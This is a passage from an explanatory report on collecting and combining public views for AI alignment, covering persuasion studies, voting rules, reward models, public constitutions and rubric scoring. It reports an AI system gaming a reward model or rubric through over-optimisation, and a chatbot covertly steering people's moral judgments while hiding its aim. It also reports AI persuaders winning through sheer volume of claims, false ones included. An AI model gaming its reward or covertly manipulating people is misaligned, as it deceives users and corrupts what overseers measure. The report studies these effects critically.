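Both kinds of persuasion shifted ratings significantly, by about 1.3 points towards strictness and half a point towards leniency. These changes seem to have lasted over the two weeks. Teng and colleagues describe them as strengthening in that time, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given just after the conversation.

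Participants found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk. Teng and colleagues infer that people were largely unaware of the attempt to influence them. The ratings are weak evidence of this, since someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still rate it highly.

The chatbot's instructions show why people might not notice the attempt to steer them. It was told to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and never to reveal which way it was pushing. To make someone judge an act more strictly, it asked about foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences. To make someone judge it more leniently, it asked about the motives of the person who had acted and the pressure that person was under. Any of these questions could appear in an honest interview. The chatbot steered people by selecting questions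 that led them to consider mainly reasons against their original judgment.

The experiment does not fully separate the effect of steering from the effect of thinking. The chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and people might move that way anyway if they spent five minutes thinking about an act they had rated quickly. The comparison conversations were about pets, so they don't rule this out. Extreme ratings also tend to become less extreme when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues found no sign of this over five minutes, but by the follow-up, high ratings had fallen for acts that the chatbot never discussed. Some of the lasting move towards leniency may therefore have had nothing to do with the chatbot. Choosing the direction of the push at random for every participant would measure its effect more cleanly.

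### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people unusually good at persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a human or AI persuader.

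AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans tested. They beat the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and an AI system increased it by about 21p.

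The AI systems' main advantage appears to be how much they can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. The AI systems' conversations contained about 37 checkable claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, the number fell to about 12, and the system was no longer more persuasive than specially coached debaters. The number of claims predicted how far people's views shifted, whether or not the claims were true.

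People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied, and false claims were as strongly linked as true ones to feeling that they had learned a lot. So a respondent's report that she learned a great deal from an interview doesn't show that it clarified anything.

An interviewer that asks short questions and makes few claims would lose much of this advantage. But it might still be as persuasive as a coached debater, and Teng and colleagues' chatbot worked mainly through questions.

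### Tests for telling clarification from steering

Suppose a respondent prefers a higher income to a shorter working week before an interview, but prefers the shorter week afterwards. She may have found a better reason, or the interviewer may have pushed her, and her new answer looks the same either way. Researchers could use several checks to tell which happened.

One safeguard is to tell respondents in advance which way the interviewer leans. This is honest, but little evidence suggests that it protects them. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. Disclosure is still useful because respondents can take the leaning into account when they look back on the conversation.

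Balanced arguments help more. Rahman and colleagues found that judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. But giving each side the same number of words doesn't make the arguments equally strong, especially if the model argues better for one side. Order matters too. Earlier work had found that judges may favour whoever speaks second, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time and then swapped their positions. A fair debate between two sides can also leave out a third concern. For example, a debate between the shorter week and higher incomes might never mention who looks after the nurse's patients.

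Interviewers with opposed leanings make it possible to measure steering. A researcher randomly gives half the respondents an interviewer that leans towards the shorter week, and the other half one that leans towards higher incomes. Both interviewers have the same facts and the same amount of time. If *a* and *b* are the changes in support for the shorter week in the two groups, then:

shared change = (*a* + *b*) / 2

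steering = (*a* − *b*) / 2

Suppose half of each group supports the shorter week beforehand. The results below are invented.

| | Support after the interviewer that leans towards the shorter week | Support after the interviewer that leans towards higher incomes | Shared change | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly clarification** | 62% | 58% | +10 points | 2 points |
| **Mostly steering** | 65% | 40% | +2.5 points | 12.5 points |

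In the first row, people moved towards the shorter week whichever interviewer they had, so something other than the interviewer's leaning probably changed their minds. In the second row, most of the movement depended on which interviewer they had. Respondents must learn about their interviewer's leaning afterwards and have a chance to revise their answers.

A shared change could still come from a bias that both interviewers have. If they run on the same model, for instance, both may treat paid work as people's main source of purpose. A third group that reads the same facts and thinks alone for the same length of time would help reveal such a bias. The test also measures only group averages, so it can show that an interviewer steers people but not whether it steered a particular respondent.

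A delayed retest shows which changes last, if the delay is long enough. In the Hong Kong study, the effects were intact after two weeks. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the effect of AI on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how quickly such effects fade, but they suggest that two weeks is too early to conclude that a change is permanent.

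Even a permanent change isn't necessarily a good one. The 1.9 points that remained came from AI systems that were trying to persuade, and a respondent can also forget a sound argument. The retest should therefore ask for her reason as well as her answer, and include related questions. In Teng and colleagues' study, a chatbot changed how immoral people thought an act was but had little consistent effect on how much punishment they wanted. The researchers suggest this is because blame and punishment are separate judgements and the chatbot targeted only blame. People may also have changed a number without changing much else. If a respondent has come to value free time more, some of her other answers about work should change too.

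The last check is whether she endorses the change once she knows how it came about. The researcher shows her the conversation, the interviewer's instructions, and the strongest points the interviewer left out. She then answers again and says whether she accepts the way her mind changed. This check comes closest to what matters, because people are sometimes glad that someone pushed them to consider something they had been avoiding. Teng and colleagues' participants called the chatbot convincing without knowing what it was trying to do, so their ratings don't show whether they would have accepted its influence.

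But she makes this judgement with the values she has now, so if an interviewer has led her to care more about income, she will probably approve of having been led there. She might also be so annoyed to learn about the instructions that she rejects a good argument along with the bad ones. To reduce both problems, the researcher can ask her before the interview what should be allowed to change her mind. She might accept new facts, cases she hadn't considered and contradictions in her own answers, but rule out flattery and pressure. Afterwards, she and the researcher can compare the conversation with that list.

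### An interview about the working week

The interview below is with the respondent whose two answers about the free day conflicted.

| What the interviewer asks | What she answers | Clarifying or leading? |
|---|---|---|
| "You said a 20% rise would be as good as a free day, but you turned down 25%. Would you change either answer?" | She would change the 20%. She had guessed, and she would want at least 30%. | Clarifying. The question sets out her own answers and lets her change either, both or neither. |
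| "What would you miss if you took the money?" | She would miss collecting her children from school on Fridays. | Leading if it stands alone, because she has to think only about what is wrong with the money. |
| "And what would you miss if you took the free day?" | She would miss the chance to save for her mother's care. | Clarifying. It supplies the other half of the previous question. |
| "Suppose the hospital covered your Fridays by giving your colleagues longer shifts. Would you still want them off?" | She would not. She had assumed that the hospital would hire more nurses. | Clarifying, as long as the interviewer also tests a case that counts against the pay rise. |
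| "Most parents who think carefully about this choose time with their children. Is that true of you?" | She says that it probably is. | Leading. To disagree, she would have to say that she is an unusual parent or hasn't thought carefully. |
| "I understand that you want Fridays off unless your colleagues have to cover them. What have I got wrong?" | If her mother needed a paid carer, she would take the money. | Clarifying. The question assumes that the summary has mistakes and asks her to find them. |

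An interviewer can check a question for bias by writing the version it would have asked if the respondent had leaned the other way. The question about missing the money has an obvious counterpart, which comes next in the interview. The counterpart of the question about careful parents would be "Most parents who think carefully about this choose financial security." An interviewer that chooses between these two versions according to whether the respondent leans towards free time or money is doing what the Hong Kong chatbot did.

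The system should ignore her answer to the question about careful parents but can use the rest. She wants Fridays off if the hospital hires enough nurses to cover them, and would prefer the money if her mother needed a paid carer. Before storing these preferences, the system should test the pay rise as hard as it tested the free day, for example by asking whether she would still want the money if it came with compulsory night shifts. A few months later, it can ask her to choose again without showing her her earlier answers. If she chooses differently, it can show her the old conversation and ask what has changed.

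## Combining the answers of people who disagree

Even after careful interviews, a nurse may want Fridays off while her neighbour wants a higher income. Both may have good reasons, but the country has to adopt one policy. Someone must decide whose answers count and how to combine them, and either decision can change which policy is chosen.

### Whose answers count

A company can most easily ask its own customers what they think about AI, as Anthropic did in its 80,508 interviews. For its survey of Americans' hopes for AI, Anthropic (2026) instead had the polling firm YouGov question a sample meant to represent everyone aged 16 and over, including those who don't use AI.

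YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, with quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity. Samples of equal size give people in small states too much influence, so the analysts *weighted* the answers. If a group makes up 20% of a sample but 10% of the population, each member's answer gets a weight of one half.

The results show that surveying only AI users can give a misleading picture of public opinion. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried that it would displace jobs, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all and 64% of the whole sample, so a survey of those daily users would have underestimated the public's worry by ten points. On other questions, users' answers were close to everyone else's. About 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and at home, and 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the whole sample.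 Researchers needed a sample of the wider public to know which of the users' answers were typical.

Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but this covers only random sampling error. YouGov's respondents belonged to its online panel, and people who join such panels may differ from people of the same age and education who don't, in ways that weighting can't correct.

A sample that mirrors the public also contains few members of any small group. If nurses are 1% of adults, a survey of 1,000 people will reach about ten of them, too few to tell what nurses think. In the automation case, the ministry could question 200 nurses, report their answers separately, and weight them down to 1% in the national total.

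### One set of rankings, two winners

Suppose the ministry has a good sample of 100 people, who rank the three uses of the gains as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **51 people** | Free time | Equal sharing | Higher incomes |
| **49 people** | Equal sharing | Higher incomes | Free time |

If the ministry compares the options two at a time and follows the majority, free time wins, beating both equal sharing and higher incomes by 51 to 49. A *Borda count* instead gives an option two points each time someone ranks it first and one point each time someone ranks it second. Equal sharing then wins with 149 points, against 102 for free time and 49 for higher incomes.

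Supporters of majority rule can say that most people prefer free time to equal sharing, so picking equal sharing overrules the majority. Supporters of the Borda count can reply that 49 people rank free time last, while nobody ranks equal sharing last.

Under the Borda count, adding or removing a losing option can change the winner. If the ministry drops higher incomes, which nobody ranked first, free time beats equal sharing by 51 points to 49. An official who favours equal sharing can therefore help it win by keeping higher incomes on the list. Voters can also manipulate the result. If all 51 supporters of free time pretend that equal sharing is their last choice, it falls to 98 points, higher incomes rise to 100, and free time wins with 102.

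Majority rule can fail to produce a winner. Suppose a third of people rank free time first, equal sharing second and income third; another third rank equal sharing first, income second and free time third; and the rest rank income first, free time second and equal sharing third. Each option then loses to one of the others by two to one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options only by how people rank those two, and preventing any one person from dictating the result. Anyone combining people's rankings therefore has to choose which of these conditions to give up.

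### The vote inside a reward model

AI developers make the same decision, often without noticing. They usually train a reward model on many people's comparisons without identifying who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a standard reward model trained this way ranks options as a Borda count would.

The 100 people above show why. The model gives each option one score and predicts every comparison from the gap between two scores, using the standard answer model. No three scores can reproduce what these people said. If everyone prefers equal sharing to higher incomes, equal sharing needs a much higher score. Free time runs almost level with equal sharing, so it should beat higher incomes by a wide margin too, but it does so only 51% of the time. The scores that fit best give these predictions:

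| Comparison | People who prefer the first option | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Free time or equal sharing | 51% | 33% |
| Free time or higher incomes | 51% | 69% |
| Equal sharing or higher incomes | 100% | 82% |

The trained reward model predicts the wrong win rate for every pair of options, but its predictions match each option's average win rate in the data. Free time averages 51% in both. Equal sharing averages 74.5%, so it gets the highest score, and a system that optimises this reward model would choose it. An option's average win rate is its Borda count on a different scale.

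The proof assumes unlimited data, equally many comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any option any score, so real reward models will only roughly match its result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), crediting Dai and Fleisig, adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range of answers and keeps changing as the data come in. Still, the survey concludes that every method of this kind contains a rule for making collective decisions.

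Pooling also loses information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. Suppose 80% of users find the information slightly annoying and lose 1 point each, while the other 20% gain 50 points each. Mentioning the grant then benefits users by an average of 9.2 points. But in four comparisons out of five, users prefer the answer that omits it, so the reward model scores that answer higher, and the chatbot trained on those scores learns to leave the grant out.

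Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average value of each option from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The questioner has to ask something else, such as how much of one good a person would give up for another. But they caution that a system that gives extreme feelings their full weight could end up serving a few fanatics.

Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign to the developer that something missing from the model's input, such as who is answering, affects the answers. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies. People had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. For 25% of the prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture gave the harmful reply the higher score.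 A model that predicted ranges, and scored each reply by the bottom of its range, did so for 13%, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful replies.

Such caution makes sense when a reply might be dangerous. It doesn't help decide what to do about the working week, where a wide range would only show that people disagree.

### Public statements that become a constitution

Developers can also combine people's views in a document that others can read. In AI, a *constitution* is a written set of principles that a language model uses to compare possible answers during training. Anthropic wrote one for its model Claude. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had the public write another and trained a model on it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

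1. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They turned away people who had never come across generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on one another's statements. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", before adding any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
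3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered off the subject, which left 275 statements.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by its support in both.
5. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".
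6. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

The score in step 4 is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one:

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A has 80 people and group B has 20. If 95% of A and 50% of B agree with a statement, it has 86 supporters but scores only 0.48. A second statement, supported by 86% of each group, also has 86 supporters but scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second would enter the constitution.

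About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid.

The two models were about equally good at maths, general knowledge and being helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, religion and disability. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer. But its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans of every political leaning, probably because it refused to give an opinion more often. On safety, raters' scores differed by a barely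 significant 22 points, and Huang and colleagues label the scale inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better.

These tests show that a constitution from the public need not make a model worse. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely the model follows it.

The researchers also made many decisions that could have changed the text. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because training on a constitution couldn't give the model that ability. Every principle included counted equally, however much people cared about it, and the model had to resolve conflicts between principles without guidance. In the automation case, a principle that the adviser should explain every policy fairly would probably pass. But the ministry needs to decide how to divide the gains, and a principle about that would probably split the groups and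 fail.

### Asking which value is wiser

Searching for statements that nobody dislikes can produce vague ones. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) give the example "The AI should always do the right thing", which came out of the Polis exercise. Two people can both vote for this statement and mean opposite things by it. Klingefjord and colleagues propose *Moral Graph Elicitation*, which starts from a narrower definition of a value.

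They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them beyond the choice itself. Someone who picks a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want one that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Both are criteria, but only the second reflects something she cares about for its own sake. A slogan such as "pro-choice" isn't a value in this sense, because it doesn't show what a person attends to when making a decision.

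Five hundred people, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation, took part in a trial of the method. Each participant picked one of three hard requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking what to do as she considers an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how the chatbot should respond. If someone offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good thing it protected, when they had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. GPT-4 wrote the result on a *values card*, with a title and a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. Ninety-seven percent of participants ended up with a card, including some who had begun with "Abortion is murder".

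For the nurse, a card might be called "Being there" and list moments when a patient is frightened and signs that someone wants company more than treatment. A system would learn much more from this card than from the word "care".

The system then combined the cards into a *moral graph*. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a person moves from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. A new value counts as wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old value, because the new one clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the system drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

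To find the best values for a context, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. If some people think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, the votes for A also help D. A count of direct votes would ignore this chain. In the abortion case, the most common card among participants who had considered or had an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method can find experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, though the evidence is one card on one topic.

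About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought their own card had ended up in a fair place, even if others had judged a different card wiser. The researchers also ran the Polis exercise themselves with similar samples, and participants rated it lower on every legitimacy question the researchers compared.

However, GPT-4 wrote every story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. People who agreed may have been judging the values or responding to a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph. Giving half the participants a story with the change reversed would help measure how much the storytelling influenced their answers.

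They also accept that some conflicts are about who wins and who loses, and that no wiser value will resolve them. Dividing the gains from automation is partly such a conflict. The owner of the machines may fully understand what the nurse cares about and still want to keep the money. For these cases they suggest separate models for different people, or a vote, which would again require choosing a voting rule. They left training a model on the graph to later work, so the study doesn't show how such a model would behave.

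### Statements that a group can sign

The first two procedures collect short contributions from many people. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to write one statement that all members of a small group can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

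Each member of a group of about five people writes an opinion on a public policy question. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election based on these rankings picks one. The members then write criticisms of the winning draft. The machine uses the opinions and criticisms to write new drafts and repeats the election.

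If one option beats every other head to head, the election rule always picks it. For the 100 rankings above, it would choose free time, whereas a standard reward model would choose equal sharing. This is possible because the machine predicts each person's ranking separately and never pools the answers into a single score.

More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together afterwards. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample gave similar results. An analysis of the texts found that successful statements included the views of dissenters while respecting the majority's position. The human mediators were fellow participants, though, so the comparison doesn't show how the machine would compare with professional mediators.

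The machine doesn't check facts, and the members never speak to one another. A group that wrongly believes a shorter week would close hospitals can therefore agree on a clear, fair-minded statement based on that error. People can also sign the same text and still disagree about what to do. Five people might all accept that *the gains should give people more time where services can cope, and nobody should end up poorer*, but the ministry would still not know which bill to put to parliament.

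If a single statement can't represent everyone, a system can write several. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) does this with a guarantee about representation. Suppose 100 people will be represented by five statements, with 20 people assigned to each. The system looks for the statement that would get the highest ratings from a group of 20, assigns it to that group, and repeats the process with the remaining people.

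The guarantee applies to any 20 people who would all rate the same statement highly. If all 20 would give a statement about human care for patients at least 5 out of 6, the system must give at least one of them a statement that she rates at least 5. This prevents the majority from taking all five places. The guarantee is modest, because one satisfied member is enough to meet it and a group of 19 isn't covered. It holds exactly only if the language model finds the best statement each time and predicts people's ratings correctly. The five statements would show the ministry what the main camps want, but somebody would still have to choose between them.

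### A company checks its rules against public opinion

All these procedures build something new from what people say, whereas OpenAI started from rules it already had. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's Model Spec, a long public document about how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

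OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree. Participants ranked four possible replies to each request and explained their rankings. They also wrote criteria for a good reply, and these criteria later became part of a public dataset. OpenAI didn't ask participants to read the Model Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and OpenAI compared its rankings with the participants'.

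They agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about what a model may say in areas such as politics, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80% may overstate how well the written rules alone would match people's answers, because the model that applied them had already learned from data about human preferences. The average also doesn't show who disagrees. It could be about 80% because everyone disagrees with one ranking in five, in which case the rules suit most people fairly well. But it could also be about 80% if a fifth of the participants disagree with nearly all the rankings, and then the rules suit that fifth very badly.

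OpenAI used two methods to find rule changes that would close the gaps. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, which a model checked against people's explanations. The automatic method missed that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed it. However, a researcher can't read the answers of a million people. OpenAI's own reviewers then accepted some of the proposals and rejected or postponed others. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

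According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, one accepted change clarified that the models may write political material for a broad audience, whatever party or politician it concerns. Many participants also wanted political material tailored to particular groups, and many wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected tailored political material because of the risk of large-scale political targeting, and postponed allowing erotica until it had better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account.

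By October 2025, OpenAI had said it would allow erotic content after all (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). It isn't clear whether the survey influenced this. OpenAI kept its position on targeting, and its *Model Spec* (2025) from the same month rules out using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling people about political material. A participant who looks at one tailored leaflet sees something harmless and perhaps useful. She can't see the effect of a campaign sending a different leaflet to each of ten million voters. OpenAI notes that people judged replies one at a time and didn't weigh such effects. It could describe these effects in a better survey and ask again. Instead, the company decided which public wishes to follow, and in Anthropic's survey only 15% of Americans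 said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

### Minorities and strong feelings

Suppose 1% of the public are nurses who feel strongly that people rather than machines should look after patients, while everyone else would slightly prefer cheaper care. The procedures differ in how they treat the nurses.

| Procedure | What happens to the nurses' view | What happens to the strength of their feeling |
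|---|---|---|
| **Majority vote** | It loses | Nothing records it |
| **Standard reward model** | It shifts the score by about 1% | Each comparison counts the same, however much it matters to the person |
| **Collective Constitutional AI** | The score protects it only if the software puts the nurses in a group of their own | Participants can only agree, disagree or pass, and all principles count equally |
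| **Moral Graph Elicitation** | It can rise if most people who read the story judge it wiser | The interview brings out why it matters, but each vote on a story counts the same |
| **Habermas Machine** | A nurse can get it into her group's statement by criticising the draft, but most groups of five contain no nurse | She can express it in her own words, but the election uses only rankings |
| **Generative social choice** | Five statements guarantee nothing to a group of 1%, while 100 statements would | Ratings capture some of it, if people use the scale in the same way |
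| **OpenAI's study** | It disappears into the average unless a reviewer notices it | It appears in the written explanations, and reviewers decide what to do about it |

None of these methods handles strength of feeling well, partly because people have a reason to exaggerate if they know that strong feelings count more. *Quadratic voting* tries to solve this by limiting how much emphasis each person can give. Everyone gets the same number of credits to spend across many issues, and casting *n* votes on one issue uses *n*² credits. A nurse could spend 25 credits to cast five votes on patient care, but would have fewer left for taxes or schools. In the Pell Grant case, if each of the 80 richer students in a group of 100 spent one credit against the information and each of the 20 poorer students spent 25 in favour, the poorer students would win by 100 votes to 80. But if nurses were outnumbered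 99 to 1, casting five votes each would not change the result.

A group that small needs protection that doesn't come from counting votes. One source is fair principles that people could accept without knowing which group they belong to. These might give patients a right to be seen by a human, whatever the majority prefers. Another is asking the nurses what would make each policy tolerable. Suppose they would accept a shorter week as long as machines never work a ward alone, and almost everyone else barely minds that condition. The ministry can then add it to the bill before the vote.

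## Turning answers into a working specification and testing it

Suppose the public accepts the nurses' condition that machines never work a ward alone. The ministry wants its AI adviser to respect this condition and the rest of what people said, so it has to turn their answers into a specification. It could train a reward model on the answers, write a constitution, or write a *rubric*, which is a list of weighted criteria.

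### Three forms of specification

A reward model might give 7.4 to a briefing paper that respects the nurses' condition and 6.1 to one that ignores it. The scores don't show whether the condition caused the difference. If the model has learned something wrong, its developers have to collect more answers and retrain it, which may change other scores.

When an AI's principles are written down, anyone can read them and propose changes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that even very capable models need written rules, because people can't debate limits that nobody has written down. It calls the company's rules for its models "an interface, not an implementation", because they describe the behaviour OpenAI wants rather than how to produce it. But written principles still need interpretation. A principle about machines working alone on hospital wards, for example,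 may not make clear whether it applies when one nurse watches four wards by video. OpenAI adds short examples of replies that comply and replies that don't, mostly for hard cases like this one.

A rubric might give a paper 8 points for explaining who looks after patients on the free day, and take away 6 for recommending a policy without explaining how to reverse it. A grader, usually a language model, decides which criteria the paper meets, so a critic can see where the score came from.

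| | Can people read it? | How do they correct it? | How could a system exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward model** | They see a score without reasons | Collect more answers and retrain | Find replies that score well for reasons nobody intended |
| **Constitution** | Yes, but they may interpret a principle differently | Amend the text, then check that the system's behaviour changes | Interpret a vague principle in a convenient way |
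| **Weighted criteria** | Yes, including how much each criterion counts | Delete a criterion or change its weight | Meet each criterion superficially and neglect whatever is not on the list |

### From ratings to a score

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI built rubrics from the answers of the roughly 1,000 people in the company's collective alignment study. Participants ranked four replies to each chatbot request, then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw.

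The researchers removed unclear and irrelevant entries, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. The *full* rubrics contain all of these, even those that conflict. The *core* rubrics contain up to four highly rated criteria per request that don't conflict or repeat one another. A language model did much of the merging and rewriting, and people reviewed the results.

One request was about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Its full rubric favours presenting arguments on both sides, but also favours taking a clear, one-sided stance. The core rubric keeps only the preference for presenting both sides, so it doesn't reflect the wishes of someone who wanted a straight answer. Under the core rubric, an answer should give evidence from real trials, cover the pros and cons thoroughly, discuss whether people would work less, and avoid implying that poorer people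 are lazy.

To score a reply with a full rubric, the system adds up the weights of the criteria that the reply meets and divides by the highest total any reply could reach. The weight of each criterion is:

weight = mean rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but each extra person adds less. A rubric for the ministry's adviser might look like this, with invented ratings:

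| Criterion | People who rated it | Mean rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what each policy would cost a family | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| Recommends one policy | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests that people who want fewer hours are lazy | 16 | −6 | −12 |
| Explains who looks after patients on the free day | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The highest possible total is 20. A reply that explains the costs but forgets the patients scores 0.5.

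The last criterion came from one nurse, and it counts as much as one that 16 people rated. That protects a concern only she thought of, but it would also protect an eccentric demand, because nobody else had a chance to rate it. The second criterion doesn't affect the score, but if eight people gave it 10 and eight gave it −10, everyone cares a great deal whether the adviser makes a recommendation.

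With a core rubric, the score is the share of criteria that the reply meets. In one of Hitzig and colleagues' examples, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One version of GPT-5 met two of the four criteria and another met all four. One criterion the first version missed was encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't urge this can delete that criterion and see that the second version still wins, three out of three to two out of three. A reward model offers no such way to check whether an objection changes which reply wins.

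### What the validation shows

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. They used 140 of the original requests, and participants ranked three replies to each: the crowd's earlier favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be clearer and more helpful without reference to the criteria.

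When a participant preferred one of two replies, the preferred reply had the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rate was similar for new and returning participants, and for full and core rubrics. Hitzig and colleagues also averaged all participants' rankings into one order for each request. The full rubrics matched this order on 75% of the pairs and the core rubrics on 76%.

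The second result is higher because averaging removes disagreement between people. If 60 out of 100 people prefer reply A to reply B, a score that favours A matches the group's overall ranking but only 60 of the individual rankings.

Disagreement also limits how well any shared score can predict individual choices. Hitzig and colleagues mark the agreement between raters as a line on their chart, but don't state its value in the text. Under the formula for agreement between two sessions of the same interview, if two raters agree on 55% of pairs, no shared score can be right more than about 66% of the time, so rubrics that are right a little over 60% of the time would be close to the best possible. If the raters agree on 70%, the limit is about 82%, and the same rubrics would be missing a lot.

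The validation shows that criteria from one group can help predict what other people think of new replies to the same requests. Each rubric belongs to one request, so the study can't show how to score a request for which nobody has written criteria. People's preferences were also hard to predict when two replies had similar scores, so the scores are unreliable for close calls.

The rubrics did worse on the original four replies than on the new ones, matching the crowd's order on 0.61 of pairs for the full version and 0.58 for the core. The opposite is more common, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of replies differed too much for a simple comparison. Some rewrites may have been better all round and also met more criteria, which would have made the new pairs easier to order. That is a reason not to expect the rubrics to reach 0.75 on replies from other sources.

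### Optimising the score too hard

A learned score can more easily predict which of three ordinary replies people prefer than stay accurate when a system trains for thousands of rounds to raise it. The score never exactly matches what people want. At first, replies that raise it also tend to be better. Eventually the system runs out of easy ways to make real improvements and exploits the errors in the score, so the replies get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, and siren worlds are an extreme case.

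Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that as a model is optimized against a reward model, its real quality rises, peaks and then falls. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same curve for rubrics. They trained a small language model to answer medical questions, with a weaker model as the grader. Every 20 training steps, both this grader and a stronger one marked its answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker grader's rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

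A grader that was always too generous by the same amount would not produce curves that move in opposite directions. But the stronger grader can make mistakes too, and Yang and colleagues don't treat its grades as ground truth.

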